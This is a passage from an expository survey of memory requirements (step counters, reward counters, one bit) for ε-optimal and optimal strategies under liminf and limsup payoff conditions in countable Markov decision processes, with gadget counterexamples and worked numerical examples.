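5. On an acyclic graph, every safety condition has an ε-optimal memoryless strategy. In this case, the strategy satisfies the merged condition, and therefore also liminf PP ≥ 0, with probability at least v − 3ε.

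For example, if n₁ = 10, n₂ = 50 and n₃ = 200, the controller may take any edge in the first 10 steps. The rewards must then be at least −1/2 up to step 50, at least −1/4 up to step 200, and at least −1/8 until the next deadline. To come within 0.03 of the value, the controller can use ε = 0.01, which allows a loss of 0.01 each for σ, for all the deadlines together, and for the memoryless strategy.

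In a game without chance, an opponent could delay the last bad reward beyond any deadline. In an MDP, once the strategy is fixed, delays beyond a late enough deadline have small probability, and the controller can give up the plays where they occur. This lets the proof replace a condition from the third level of the Borel hierarchy with a closed one.

### Safety on acyclic graphs

To see why safety needs no memory on an acyclic graph, let the safety value of a state be the highest probability with which the controller can avoid the bad edges forever from there. Once a play has taken a bad edge, its safety value is 0. The value of a chance state is the average of its successors' values. The value of a controlled state is the supremum of its successors' values, and if there are infinitely many successors, possibly none attains it. The controller must then give up some value, but can keep the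 losses small enough to add up to at most ε.

With the states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the controller in state k always moves to a successor whose safety value is at most ε · 2⁻ᵏ lower. A play visits each state at most once, so these losses add up to at most ε. If the start state has safety value w, the expected safety value after n steps is therefore at least w − ε, for every n.

The probability that the play has avoided the bad edges so far is at least this expected value, because the safety value is 0 after a bad edge and at most 1 otherwise. So the probability of avoiding them for n steps is at least w − ε for every n, and the same bound holds for avoiding them forever.

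The last conclusion is possible because a play that violates a safety condition does so at some finite step. For other conditions, moving to states with high values can fail. On the ladder from the first section, every state has value 1, but a controller who keeps moving up loses.

*Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to MDPs with cycles, as long as every strategy visits each state only finitely often with probability 1. The expected number of visits to each state s then has a bound R(s) that holds for every strategy. The controller divides the loss allowed in s by R(s), so the expected total loss is still at most ε.

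### Why infinite branching requires a step counter

In an MDP whose states do not contain the step count, the strategy from the theorem uses a step counter. Mayr and Munday show with the following MDP that finite memory cannot replace the counter. In s, the controller chooses any number i ≥ 1 and moves to rᵢ. From rᵢ, the play returns to s with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and moves to t with probability 2⁻ⁱ. The edges into t have reward −1, the edge from t back to s has reward +1, and all other rewards are 0. A play therefore satisfies liminf PP ≥ 0 exactly when it visits t only finitely often.

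A controller with a step counter can choose i = n + 1 in s after n steps. The expected number of visits to t is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the controller wins almost surely.

With finite memory, each memory state gives a fixed positive probability of visiting t in the next round, even if the controller randomises. The smallest of these finitely many probabilities is positive, so the play visits t infinitely often with probability 1, and the controller wins with probability 0. A reward counter does not help, because the sum is 0 on every visit to s. Since the sum is −1 in t, the same MDP shows that finite memory with a reward counter is not enough for liminf TP ≥ 0.

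In games without chance and with integer rewards, a reward counter is enough for liminf TP ≥ 0 even with infinite branching. If an opponent controlled the states rᵢ, they would always move to t, and Player 1 would lose with any amount of memory. Chance makes memory useful here because the controller can reduce the risk in every round but never remove it.

### Why finite branching requires no memory

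Suppose we make the last example finitely branching by replacing the choice in s with a climb through states q₁, q₂, q₃, …, where the controller can leave qᵢ for rᵢ. If climbing has reward 0, the controller can climb forever and win without memory. If climbing has reward −1, the controller loses almost surely with any strategy, because either the play contains infinitely many climbing steps, or from some point on the controller always leaves from q₁ and visits t in about half of all rounds.

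Mayr and Munday prove that in every finitely branching MDP, the controller has ε-optimal memoryless strategies for liminf PP ≥ 0. The proof uses the distance from the start state instead of the step count. A play needs more than n steps to reach a state at distance greater than n, and only finitely many states lie within distance n.

1. Call a state *safe* if the controller can avoid negative rewards from there forever with certainty. The controller does this without memory by always taking an edge with nonnegative reward to another safe state. Treat a play as won once it reaches a safe state.
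2. Choose the times nᵢ as before. Wherever an edge with reward below −2⁻ⁱ leaves a state at distance greater than nᵢ, redirect it to a new state that has only a loop with reward −1. A play that meets all the deadlines never uses such an edge, so the value is still at least v − 2ε.
3. Among plays that never reach a safe state, the winning ones are now, up to probability 0, the *transient* ones, which visit every state only finitely often. A transient play leaves every finite set of states for good. For every i, it eventually stays at distances greater than nᵢ, where no edge with reward below −2⁻ⁱ remains, so it wins.
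4. Conversely, let s be an unsafe state. Because of finite branching, there are a number of steps k, a probability δ > 0 and a reward ℓ < 0 such that after every visit to s, whatever the controller does, a reward of at most ℓ follows within k steps with probability at least δ. A play that visits s infinitely often therefore receives such rewards infinitely often with probability 1, and loses.
5. Kiefer and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, the controller has an ε-optimal memoryless strategy for transience. Outside the safe states, the controller follows this strategy, for a total loss of at most 3ε.

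Step 4 fails with infinite branching. In the earlier example, the controller can make the probability of visiting t as small as desired, so no fixed δ works for the state s. A winning play in that example returns to s infinitely often, so winning and transience no longer coincide.

For transience itself, Kiefer and colleagues turn the problem into one about costs. They start from an almost optimal strategy with one bit of memory and adjust it so that the expected number of visits R(s) is finite for every state s from which it can still succeed. They then assign a cost of 2⁻ᵏ/R(s) to each entry into such a state, where k is the state's number, so the expected total of these costs is at most 1. They assign a large extra cost to entering a state from which the strategy has no chance of success.

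In finitely branching MDPs, some memoryless strategy minimises the expected total cost. A play that visits a state with a chance of success infinitely often has infinite cost, so such plays have probability 0 under this strategy. The extra charge ensures that the strategy enters states with no chance of success at most slightly more often than the original strategy does.

The theorem on transience also follows from the one on point payoff if the branching is finite. Each edge that leaves a state at distance d gets the reward −1/(d + 1). On a transient play, the distance tends to infinity, so the rewards tend to 0. Every other play uses some edge infinitely often, so it receives the same negative reward infinitely often. For example, suppose a random walk on 0, 1, 2, … moves up with probability p and down otherwise, except that it always moves up from 0. With these rewards, liminf PP ≥ 0 holds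 with probability 1 if p > 1/2 and with probability 0 if p ≤ 1/2.

### What follows for total and mean payoff

For total payoff, we can include the sum of rewards so far in the state. If the MDP is finitely branching, the controller needs no memory beyond this sum, so a reward counter is enough in the original MDP. If the MDP is infinitely branching, the controller also needs a step counter.

For mean payoff, the state has to contain both counters, because otherwise it does not determine the average. The graph is then acyclic, so a memoryless strategy is enough on it whatever the branching. Mayr and Munday point out that the step counter is needed for different reasons in the two cases. For total payoff, the need comes from the point-payoff theorem and disappears when branching is finite. The mean payoff itself depends on the number of steps, so the step counter is still needed when branching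 is finite.

### From ε-optimal to optimal strategies

If an optimal strategy exists, the memory that is enough for ε-optimal strategies is also enough for an optimal one. Kiefer and colleagues prove this for any prefix-independent condition for which every state has an ε-optimal memoryless strategy for every ε > 0:

- For every ε > 0, there is a single memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from all states.
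- There is a single memoryless strategy that is optimal from every state that has an optimal strategy.

Kiefer and colleagues prove the first result by fixing good memoryless strategies on larger and larger sets of states. Donald Ornstein introduced this construction in 1969 for the goal of reaching a set of states. The method from the first section, in which a player always follows the lowest-numbered winning strategy, does not work here because a strategy that is ε-optimal from its start state may do badly after an unlucky chance event.

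For liminf PP ≥ 0, the second result then follows by changing the probabilities so that every state has value 1:

1. Keep only the states that have an optimal strategy and a positive value. In controlled states, keep only the edges that lead to a state of the same value.
2. In each chance state, multiply the probability of every edge by the value of its target and divide by the value of the state. Suppose a state leads with probability 1/2 each to states with values 0.8 and 0.4. Its own value is 0.6, so the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. They always add up to 1, because the value of a chance state is the average of its successors' values.
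3. In the new MDP, called the *conditioned MDP*, the controller can win almost surely from every state. Multiplying a strategy's probability of winning there by the value of the start state gives its probability of winning in the original MDP.
4. The conditioned MDP has no new edges, so it is still finitely branching or acyclic if the original was. The point-payoff theorems therefore apply to it, and by the first result there is a memoryless strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2 from every state.
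5. This strategy in fact wins almost surely. By *Lévy's zero-one law*, the probability of winning given the play so far tends to 0 on almost every losing play. Since the strategy is memoryless and the condition is prefix-independent, this probability depends only on the current state and is always at least 1/2. Losing plays therefore have probability 0.

By step 3, the same strategy attains the value in the original MDP, so it wins almost surely from states with value 1. As before, if the states contain counters, it becomes a strategy with counters.

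The theorem applies to liminf TP ≥ 0 even though this condition is not prefix-independent, because storing the sum in the state turns it into liminf PP ≥ 0, which is prefix-independent. For example, the play from the first section with rewards −5, 0, 0, … then has rewards −5, −5, −5, …. Removing its first edge leaves a play that starts in a state with sum −5 and still receives −5 at every step, so both plays fail the condition.

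In the three-state MDP, the controller can win almost surely from (a, r) and (b, r) for every sum r with the same strategy, which moves to c as soon as the sum is at least 0. Every strategy loses from (c, −2), so every strategy is optimal there.

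## Why liminf mean payoff in countable MDPs needs both counters

Mayr and Munday construct two MDPs with value 1 to show that liminf MP ≥ 0 requires both counters. In the first, any controller with only a step counter and finite memory wins with probability 0. In the second, any controller with only a reward counter and finite memory wins with probability 0. Both results hold even if the controller randomises.

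### Older examples

Researchers have known since the 1960s that memory can help with long-run averages when there are infinitely many states. In 1967, Ross described a chain of states s₁, s₂, s₃, … in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, and Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook contains a similar one. In sₖ, the controller can stay with reward −1/k or move on to sₖ₊₁ with reward −1. A deterministic memoryless strategy either moves on forever, with average −1, or stays in some sₖ forever, with average −1/k.

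A controller who stays k times in each sₖ before moving on does better. When the controller leaves sₙ, the sum is −2n after n(n + 3)/2 steps, so the average is −4/(n + 3), which tends to 0. Either counter alone is enough for this strategy. Ross notes that randomisation can replace the memory, since a controller who leaves sₖ with probability 1/k at each step also gets an average of 0.

In another MDP from the same work, randomisation is not quite enough. Each visit to state 0 costs 1, and everything else is free. From 0, the play climbs through states 1, 2, 3, …, and each step up succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads back to 0. In state i, the controller can stop climbing, and from then on the play returns to 0 with probability 2⁻ⁱ per step. A controller who always stops at height i returns to 0 every 3 − 2¹⁻ⁱ steps on average:

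| Height | Average time between visits to 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2.9375 | −0.3404 |
| 10 | 2.998 | −0.3336 |

Every memoryless strategy, randomised or not, gets less than −1/3. A controller who uses height 1 for a while, then height 2 for longer, and so on, gets exactly −1/3. Fisher and Ross published an example of this kind in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (1968), settling Cyrus Derman's question of whether memoryless strategies are always good enough.

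Memoryless strategies can still get arbitrarily close to −1/3. But in 1971, Ross showed in *On the Nonexistence of ε-Optimal Randomized Stationary Policies* that in other MDPs they cannot get close to the best average. The IISc lecture slides *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* give a simple example, described here with 1 subtracted from every reward. The controller climbs through states 1, 2, 3, … with reward −1 per step, and in any state i it can turn back, also with reward −1. With probability 1/(i + 1)² the turn fails, and the play ends in a sink with reward −1 forever. Otherwise the play returns to state 1 over i steps with reward +1 each.

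If the controller turns back at height 1, then at height 2, and so on, it avoids the sink forever with probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. Starting at height 10 instead raises this probability to 10/11, and starting higher brings it arbitrarily close to 1. On plays that avoid the sink, the sum returns to 0 after every round, and the lowest average of each round tends to 0. The value for liminf MP ≥ 0 is therefore 1.

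With finite memory, the probability that the next round ends in the sink or climbs forever is positive and depends only on the current memory state. Since there are finitely many memory states, these probabilities have a positive minimum, so the controller loses with probability 1. Adding a reward counter is not enough for liminf MP ≥ 0, because during the climb the sum of rewards in state i is always 1 − i. A step counter does help, because it lets the controller climb higher in later rounds.

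### A gadget in which the controller must copy chance

To show that a step counter with finite memory is not enough either, Mayr and Munday build a chain of gadgets, numbered by n. In each gadget, chance picks a branch and the controller receives that branch's reward. All branches lead to the same state cₙ, where the controller then picks a branch and loses the amount assigned to it. Each branch except the highest also carries a small risk of falling into a sink with reward −1 forever.

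In this version, every gadget has three branches, and the gadgets start at number 100. Logarithms are natural, m stands for 10ⁿ, and the numbers in brackets are for n = 1000.

| Branch | Probability that chance picks it | Reward if chance picks it | Reward if the controller picks it | Risk if the controller picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/log n (0.145) | 0 | 0 | 1/(n log n) (0.000145) |
| 1 | 1/log log n (0.517) | m | −m | 1/(n log n log log n) (0.000075) |
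| 2 | the rest (0.338) | 2m | −2m | 0 |

If the controller copies the random choice, the sum is 0 again at the end of the gadget. If it picks a higher branch than the random one, the sum falls by at least m, which outweighs all earlier rewards and pushes the average far below −1. If the controller picks a lower branch, it takes a greater risk than necessary and keeps some reward, but this gain is useless because the amounts in the next gadget are so much larger.

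Before entering the first gadget, the controller can skip any number of gadgets. Each skip lowers the payoff by 1, and the controller recovers this loss when it enters a gadget, so it loses if it skips forever. Skipping a gadget takes as many steps as playing it, so the state determines the step count and a step counter gives the controller no extra information.

### Copying works

A controller who copies chance falls into the sink in gadget n with probability 1/(n log² n) through branch 0 and 1/(n log n (log log n)²) through branch 1. The controller survives forever with positive probability exactly when these risks have a finite sum, because a product of factors 1 − aₙ, with each aₙ < 1, is positive exactly when the aₙ have a finite sum.

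The sum of 1/(n log² n) over n ≥ 2 is finite. Each of the 2ᵏ terms from n = 2ᵏ to n = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 is at most 1/(2ᵏ(k log 2)²), so together they add at most 2.1/k², and the sum of these bounds over k ≥ 1 is finite. A similar argument works for the other risk.

From gadget N onwards, the total risk is close to 1/log N + 1/log log N. For N = 1000 this is 0.66, and the controller survives with probability about 0.52. To survive with probability 0.9, it has to skip to a gadget whose number has about 5,800 digits. Since it can skip arbitrarily far, the value is 1.

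### Confusing two branches is fatal

Now suppose the controller has a step counter and one bit of memory. Neither cₙ nor the step count shows what chance picked, so only the bit can record it. With three branches and two memory states, at least two branches must leave the controller in the same memory state. (Random memory updates don't help, because for each branch there is a memory state that is at least as good as any other.)

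If the controller confuses branches 0 and 1, its best option is to pick one of these two. Let α be the probability that it picks branch 1. It can then fail in two ways, apart from the risks that it also takes when copying:

- Chance picks 0 and the controller picks 1, which ruins the average. This has probability α/log n.
- Chance picks 1, the controller picks 0 and falls into the sink. This has probability (1 − α)/(n log n log log n).

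Since α or 1 − α is at least 1/2, the controller fails in gadget n with probability at least 1/(2n log n log log n). If it confuses branch 2 with a lower branch, the bound is the same up to a constant factor.

These bounds have an infinite sum. Grouping the terms 1/(n log n log log n) as before gives at least 0.7/((k + 1) log(k + 1)) for group k. Grouping these numbers again, from k = 2ʲ to k = 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1, gives at least 0.5/(j + 1) per group, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. The bound for each gadget holds whatever happened earlier, so the controller loses with probability 1, because the play either falls into the sink or its average drops below −1 infinitely often.

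A reward counter solves the problem, because a controller who has copied chance so far arrives in cₙ with a sum of 0, m or 2m, which identifies the branch.

### More and more branches

Three memory states are enough for the version with three branches. Mayr and Munday let the number of branches grow with n so that no finite memory is enough. Branch i has probability 1/logᵢ₊₁ n, where logᵢ is the logarithm applied i times, and its risk is the risk of branch i − 1 divided by logᵢ₊₁ n. The highest branch again has the remaining probability and no risk.

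Copying branch i always carries a small enough risk, because the risks in which the last logarithm is squared have a finite sum. If chance picks branch i + 1 and the controller picks branch i, the probability of a fall is the risk of branch i divided by logᵢ₊₂ n. This equals the risk of branch i + 1, and the sum of these risks over all n is infinite.

New branches must not arrive too quickly. Mayr and Munday add one only when two conditions hold:

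1. The risk of copying the new risky branch in all later gadgets adds up to at most 2⁻ⁱ, where i is the number of risky branches. The total risk of copying is then finite although the number of branches is not.
2. Since the last new branch, the smallest possible risks from confusing two branches have added up to at least 1. Over all gadgets they therefore have an infinite sum.

With these rules, gadgets first have three branches at about n = 5 × 10²³. They first have four at a value of n whose number of digits itself has about 1,300 digits.

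Once there are enough branches, a controller with a fixed number of memory states cannot distinguish between two of the risky branches in every gadget. It therefore wins with probability 0, even with a step counter and randomisation, although the value is 1. The same is true if the memory grows with n but always has at least three fewer states than there are branches. Mayr and Munday contrast this with another MDP, where any memory that grows without bound is enough.

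### Why a step counter is enough for expected averages

Maximising the limsup of the expected average reward requires less memory. Mayr and Munday cite a 1987 result by Theodore Hill and Victor Pestien that good randomised strategies for this objective exist that use only a step counter. The expected reward at a given step depends only on how likely each state and each choice is at that step, and a randomised strategy with a step counter can reproduce these probabilities.

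In gadget 1000 of the version with three branches, the controller could pick branches 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.145, 0.517 and 0.338, regardless of what chance picked. The expected reward at every step of the gadget is then the same as with copying. But the controller's branch matches chance's only about 40% of the time and is higher about 30% of the time. The expected average doesn't suffer because wins and losses cancel between plays, but almost every play violates liminf MP ≥ 0.

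### A gadget in which time varies

Mayr and Munday also give a gadget on an acyclic graph for which a reward counter plus finite memory is not enough. The random choice now has no reward but determines how many steps the play takes to reach cₙ. The controller's choice gives a negative reward that the next step cancels. The probabilities and risks are the same as before.

In a version with three branches, let branch i take n·mⁱ⁺¹ steps if chance picks it and cost mⁱ⁺¹ if the controller picks it. Here m is large enough that at most n·m steps come before the gadget. For n = 10 and m = 1000, the table shows the average just after the controller pays, leaving out the steps before the gadget, which can bring these numbers closer to 0 by at most half:

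| Chance's branch | Steps | Controller pays 10³ | Controller pays 10⁶ | Controller pays 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴ | −0.1 | −100 | −100,000 |
| 1 | 10⁷ | −0.0001 | −0.1 | −100 |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | −0.0000001 | −0.0001 | −0.1 |

If the controller picks the same branch as chance, the average never falls below −1/n in gadget n, which tends to 0. A higher branch loses too much reward for the time that has passed, and a lower one loses less but is riskier. In the variant where the total reward in cₙ is always 0, the controller must again match chance, but a reward counter doesn't help. A step counter is enough, because the branch lengths differ so much that the controller can tell from the step count which branch chance picked.

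### One MDP that needs both counters

A single MDP can combine the two chains of gadgets. A fair coin toss at the start decides whether the play enters the chain in which rewards vary or the one in which time varies. With both counters, the controller can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. With only one counter and finite memory, it wins with probability 0 in one of the chains, so it wins with probability at most 1/2 overall.

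### Restarts and almost-sure strategies

These MDPs have no optimal strategy, because every attempt to win risks falling into the sink. To prove the same bounds for almost-sure strategies, Mayr and Munday replace each sink with a fresh copy of the whole chain. A fall now brings a penalty that pushes the average below −1. A reward immediately cancels the penalty, and the controller starts again in the new copy. Where necessary, extra states keep path lengths equal, so that the state still determines the step count in the chain with varying rewards.

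A controller with enough memory can now win almost surely. In each copy, it skips far enough ahead that the risk of falling is at most 1/2, and then it matches the random choices. The probability of at least i restarts is then at most 2⁻ⁱ, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many restarts, and the controller wins in the last copy.

With finite memory and only the counter that doesn't help, the controller still wins with probability 0. If the play restarts infinitely often, the penalties push the average below −1 infinitely often. If it restarts only finitely often, it eventually stays in one copy, and by the earlier argument, a play that never falls has an average below −1 infinitely often with probability 1. Almost-sure strategies for liminf MP ≥ 0 can therefore require both counters too.

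### Total payoff

The chain with varying rewards also works for liminf TP ≥ 0. Once the controller enters the first gadget, the sum stays at or above 0 if the controller copies the random choices, but becomes very negative if the controller picks too high a branch. A step counter with finite memory is therefore not enough for ε-optimal strategies for total payoff, or for almost-sure ones if restarts are added to the chain.

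The chain in which time varies does not work for total payoff. Even a controller who copies chance has a very negative sum each time it takes a negative reward, so no strategy can win. No finitely branching MDP could replace the chain, because a reward counter is always enough for liminf TP ≥ 0 in such MDPs.

For infinitely branching MDPs, Mayr and Munday use the MDP from the previous section, in which the controller repeatedly picks a number i and the play visits t with probability 2⁻ⁱ. They adapted it from an example for co-Büchi conditions.

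| MDP | Branching | Winning probability is 0 with | Enough memory | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gadgets with varying rewards | finite | step counter and finite memory | reward counter | liminf MP ≥ 0, liminf TP ≥ 0 |
| gadgets with varying time | finite | reward counter and finite memory | step counter | liminf MP ≥ 0 |
| repeated choice of i | infinite | reward counter and finite memory | step counter | liminf PP ≥ 0, liminf TP ≥ 0 |

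A coin toss between the MDPs in the first and last rows gives an infinitely branching MDP in which total payoff needs both counters.

### Two successors and small rewards

The gadgets have more and more branches, irrational probabilities and enormous rewards. Mayr and Munday show that most of this is unnecessary:

- A binary tree can replace a state with many successors. Extra steps in the row for skipping gadgets keep the step count tied to the state.
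- Rational numbers less than 2⁻ⁿ above the original probabilities can replace them. The changes have a finite sum, so every finite sum stays finite and every infinite sum stays infinite.
- If the highest branch is k, a path of k·m edges can replace an edge with reward j·m. The first j·m edges have reward 1 and the others have reward 0, so every branch has the same length. Negative rewards work in the same way.

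For total payoff, all three changes can be made together, so a step counter with finite memory is not enough for liminf TP ≥ 0 even if every state has at most two successors and all rewards are −1, 0 or 1.

For mean payoff, the third change causes a problem in the chain with varying rewards. Picking one branch too high still loses m, but only after at least k·m steps in the gadget, so it lowers the average by at most 1/k, which tends to 0 as the number of branches grows. Mayr and Munday therefore use unbounded rewards to prove this bound for two successors and rational probabilities. They leave open whether a step counter with finite memory is enough for liminf MP ≥ 0 when rewards are bounded.

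The chain with varying time doesn't have this problem. If the controller loses reward in single steps of −1, picking too high a branch leads to so many such steps that they make up at least half of the play so far. The average then falls to −1/2 or lower, so a reward counter with finite memory is not enough for liminf MP ≥ 0, even with two successors and rewards −1, 0 and 1.

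## Limsup conditions in countable MDPs

A limsup condition is easier to satisfy than the matching liminf condition, but in a countable MDP it can require more memory. Mayr and Munday prove this for the single rewards in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*. The controller again wants the condition to hold with the highest possible probability. The table shows which memory is always enough:

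| Strategies | Branching | liminf PP ≥ 0 | limsup PP ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimal | finite | none | step counter and one bit |
| ε-optimal | infinite | step counter | step counter and one bit |
| optimal, where they exist | finite | none | step counter, or randomisation without memory |
| optimal, where they exist | infinite | step counter | step counter, or randomisation without memory |

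Deterministic strategies are enough except where the table mentions randomisation. Under limsup, ε-optimal strategies need both the step counter and the bit. There are MDPs with value 1 in which every strategy with only a step counter wins with probability 0, and others in which every strategy with only finite memory does, even with randomisation.

### Rewards that approach 0 from below

As explained in the first section, limsup PP ≥ 0 is a Büchi condition if all rewards are integers. With real rewards, a sequence such as −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, … satisfies it without reaching 0. The condition is then a conjunction of infinitely many Büchi conditions, where the i-th requires infinitely many rewards of at least −2⁻ⁱ.

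Deterministic optimal strategies for limsup PP ≥ 0 can need infinite memory, whereas for a Büchi condition, a controller who has an optimal strategy also has a deterministic memoryless one. Suppose the controller can climb from s through states r₁, r₂, r₃, … with reward −1 per step, and can return from each rᵢ to s with reward −1/i. Returning first from r₁, then from r₂, and so on satisfies limsup PP ≥ 0. A deterministic controller with finite memory either eventually climbs forever, which gives limsup −1, or returns from only finitely many heights. If J is the greatest of these heights, the limsup is at most −1/J.

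A memoryless controller can win almost surely by tossing a fair coin at every rᵢ to decide whether to return. With probability 1, the play then returns from every height infinitely often. Randomisation cannot replace memory in this way under liminf, where the controller loses if a bad reward keeps recurring, however rarely.

### Ladders instead of infinite branching

Infinite branching makes no difference under limsup because a ladder can replace any state that has infinitely many successors. The controller climbs the ladder with reward −1 per step and leaves at the rung for the successor it wants. Climbing forever loses, so the controller gains nothing by never choosing a successor. If it leaves, the negative rewards on the way don't affect whether it wins, since a limsup condition only requires good rewards to occur infinitely often.

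A finite-memory strategy for the ladder version also gives one for the original MDP. In the original, the controller draws the successor and the new memory state in a single step, with the same probabilities as it would have when leaving the ladder. Step counters do not carry over this way, because a ladder adds steps. Mayr and Munday therefore write the step count into the states first and add the ladders afterwards.

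Under liminf, neither −1 nor 0 works as the reward for climbing, as the earlier example with the states q₁, q₂, q₃, … showed.

### Why the controller needs to count

*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* includes an MDP in which a controller has to balance two small probabilities. In each round, the controller picks a number i. The round brings a good reward of 0 with probability 2⁻ⁱ and ends in a sink with probability 3⁻ⁱ. All other rewards, including every reward in the sink, are −1.

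A controller with finite memory loses with probability 1, for the same reason as in the previous section's MDP with a sink. Picking each number once is not enough either, because the expected number of good rewards is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The controller does better by picking each i exactly 2ⁱ times before moving on to i + 1. If the play survives, the picks of each i give at least one good reward with probability above 0.6, so good rewards occur infinitely often. The risk of falling into the sink is at most (2/3)ⁱ for each i. Starting at i = 12 gives a total risk of about 0.023, and starting at a larger i makes it as small as desired, so the value is 1.

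If all rounds have the same length, a step counter is enough for this strategy. Hill proved in 1979 that Büchi conditions have ε-optimal strategies that use only a step counter whenever the controller makes choices in only finitely many states, and asked whether this holds in general. Forty years later, Kiefer and colleagues showed that it does not.

### A chain of trees that defeats a step counter

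Their counterexample is an infinite chain of finite trees T₁, T₂, T₃, …, where the play enters Tₙ with probability 1/n and otherwise skips it. The goal states lie at the bottom of the trees, and the controller has to visit goal states infinitely often. In each of its states inside a tree, the controller can move up or down. Moving down leads through risky states, each with a small probability of sending the play into a losing sink.

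A controller that always moves up never reaches a goal. One that always moves down reaches a goal with at least some fixed probability in each tree it enters. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, it would visit goals infinitely often, but it passes so many risky states that it almost surely falls into the sink.

One bit of memory is enough. In each tree, the controller moves down until it visits a goal state, sets the bit, and then moves up for the rest of the tree. It is as likely to visit a goal in each tree as if it always moved down, but it takes far less risk. It can make the remaining risk as small as desired by always moving up in the first k trees, for large enough k, so the value is 1.

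A controller without memory cannot copy this, since it can arrive in the same state with or without having visited a goal. For any memoryless strategy, let tₙ be the probability that a play entering Tₙ visits a goal there and avoids the sink, and let dₙ be the probability that it falls into the sink there. The controller visits goals infinitely often with positive probability only if the sum of tₙ/n is infinite, and it avoids the sink forever with positive probability only if the sum of dₙ/n is finite. Kiefer and colleagues prove that dₙ ≥ 0.008 · tₙ for every memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, so the second sum is infinite whenever the first is.

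They then lengthen some paths so that all paths to a given state take the same number of steps. A step counter adds no information in the resulting MDP, so every strategy that uses only a step counter wins with probability 0. Starting with a fair coin toss that chooses between this MDP and the one with the numbers i gives a single MDP of value 1 in which a strategy with only a step counter, or with only finite memory, wins with probability at most 1/2.

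### What the bit does in general

In every MDP, a step counter and one bit suffice for ε-optimal strategies. If the states already contain the step count, the graph is acyclic and one bit is enough. To win with probability within ε of the value, the controller may have to move repeatedly to states of lower value while keeping the total loss below ε.

The proof divides the states into rings around the start state and allows a smaller loss in each successive ring. The controller must get at least one good reward in each ring. If it stayed in a ring for a long time, it could get many good rewards and give up some value for each, so it should head for the next ring as soon as it has one.

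The bit records whether the controller has already succeeded in the current ring. It serves the same purpose in the games without chance where Player 1 needs limsup TP ≥ 0 and either pursues the current goal or keeps a win possible. One bit is enough for infinitely many rings because it only has to store whether the next goal is in an odd- or even-numbered ring. In ring 5, an odd bit means that the controller still needs a good reward there, and an even bit means that it is on its way to ring 6. The rings are wide enough that a play is very unlikely to fall back two rings, which would make the controller misread the bit.

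For real rewards, Mayr and Munday reduce the problem to a single Büchi condition. They choose distances n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … such that some strategy, with probability within 2ε of the value, wins and gets a reward of at least −2⁻ⁱ between distances nᵢ₋₁ and nᵢ for every i. An edge is *good* if, for some i, it lies within distance nᵢ and has a reward of at least −2⁻ⁱ. With finite branching, only finitely many edges are good for any one i. A play on an acyclic graph never repeats an edge, so if it uses good edges infinitely often, the limsup of their rewards is at least 0. The controller can therefore follow the one-bit strategy for the Büchi condition of using good edges infinitely often.

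Under liminf, the controller doesn't have to remember past successes, because it only has to avoid a fixed set of edges. A limsup condition also requires it to reach certain goals, and the moves that reach them often lower the value.

### Why optimal strategies can do without the bit

An optimal strategy never moves to a state of lower value, so it has no loss of value to limit. Suppose a strategy wins almost surely from the start state. If we remove the states and transitions it never uses, the controller can win almost surely from every remaining state.

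Suppose again that the graph is acyclic. In ring i, the controller follows a memoryless strategy that gets a reward of at least −2⁻ⁱ inside the ring with probability at least 1/2. If the attempt fails, the controller can still win almost surely from the current state, and the attempt in the next ring again succeeds with probability at least 1/2. With probability 1, infinitely many attempts succeed. On graphs with cycles, the controller needs a step counter to do this. If the value is below 1, the conditioned MDP from the liminf proofs reduces the problem to the case where the controller can win almost surely.

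Randomisation can replace the step counter. In ring i, the controller mostly plays for a reward of at least −2⁻ⁱ, but with small positive probabilities it makes the moves that lead to every other goal as well. There are then two kinds of play:

- A play that leaves every finite set of states for good passes through all the rings and succeeds in each with probability at least 1/4.
- A play that returns to some state infinitely often has, after each visit, the same positive chance of reaching any given goal.

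In both cases, the controller wins with probability 1.

The chain of trees has no optimal strategy, because every attempt to win risks the sink. Kiefer and colleagues change it so that play continues after a fall, but falls must happen only finitely often. This is a parity condition with three colours, in which goal states have colour 2, falls have colour 3 and everything else has colour 1. A controller with one bit now wins almost surely, since the probability of i falls is at most 2⁻ⁱ, but a step counter alone still wins with probability 0. So optimal strategies can need the bit too when only finitely many failures are allowed. According to *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, a step counter and one bit are enough for every parity condition.

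For the strict condition limsup PP > 0, it is still open how much memory optimal strategies need. Fixing a small margin works for ε-optimal strategies but not for optimal ones, because an optimal strategy may have no single margin that all its plays meet. For example, if chance picks a number k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and then leads to a loop with reward 1/k, every play satisfies limsup PP > 0, but for every fixed margin some plays fall below it. With integer rewards the question does not arise, because limsup PP > 0 means limsup PP ≥ 1.

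### Mean and total payoff

Mayr and Munday named limsup conditions as a topic for future work in 2023, and no later paper appears to state how much memory limsup MP ≥ 0 and limsup TP ≥ 0 need in countable MDPs. Upper bounds follow from the theorems above in the same way as for liminf. If the states contain the sum of rewards, limsup TP ≥ 0 becomes limsup PP ≥ 0, and if they contain both counters, so does limsup MP ≥ 0:

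| Condition | ε-optimal | Optimal, where they exist |
|---|---|---|
| limsup TP ≥ 0 | both counters and one bit | both counters, or a reward counter and randomisation |
| limsup MP ≥ 0 | both counters and one bit | both counters |

For limsup TP ≥ 0 with integer rewards, a reward counter alone is enough for optimal strategies, because adding the running sum of rewards to the state turns the condition into a Büchi condition.

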